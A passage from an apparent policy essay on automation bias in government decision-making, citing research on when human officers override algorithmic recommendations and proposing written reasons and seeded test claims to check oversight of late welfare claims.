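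Access to information that the software lacks may matter even more. Staff who screen reports of child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score, and for a time a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a 2020 paper by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They could see that the score did not fit the details of the call and the family's history.

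Similarly, welfare officers in Australia's job seeker penalty scheme rejected 27% of providers' allegations after talking to the people concerned. The allegations did not come from a predictive model, so the figure is only a rough guide to how staff treat software. Time and good information helped the officers only with the question they were asked, since they never considered the choice that the system left out.

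Some evidence also supports recording reasons. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 2000) found that people in a simulated flight task made fewer errors of this kind when they knew they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A duty to give reasons could have the same effect on an official who expects someone to read them.

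It could also have the opposite effect if officers have to explain only departures. In *Bias in the Loop*, Jacob Beck, Stephanie Eckman, Christoph Kern and Frauke Kreuter reported a 2025 experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling images. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions. This supports asking for written reasons on every late claim, whether the officer accepts or refuses it, though each claim would take a few more minutes.

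Under the Canadian draft, refusal letters from Level II upwards would have to describe "how the system output was used by human officers". This requirement is useful because an officer who had only clicked "accept" would have to say so to describe the process truthfully.

Managers also need a way to find out whether any of this works. In a May 2026 checklist, the EDPS (2026) suggests measuring how often staff override a system and how many errors they detect, reporting the figures to management, and repeating the training when the system's logic changes. This advice has not been tested in a trial. Error detection is the more useful measure because it shows whether staff intervene in the right cases. A department could insert 20 test claims with deliberately wrong recommendations among the real ones. If officers caught 12, it would know that about 40% of such errors were getting through, which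 the override rate alone could not show.

These remedies reduce the time the department saves. If an officer reads the woman's letter and reaches a view before seeing the recommendation, each late claim still takes about fifteen minutes, and the 1,200 claims still take 300 hours. The model then serves as a second opinion, which may be worth having. It saves significant time only if officers read less, and that mostly disadvantages people whose circumstances the model does not recognise.
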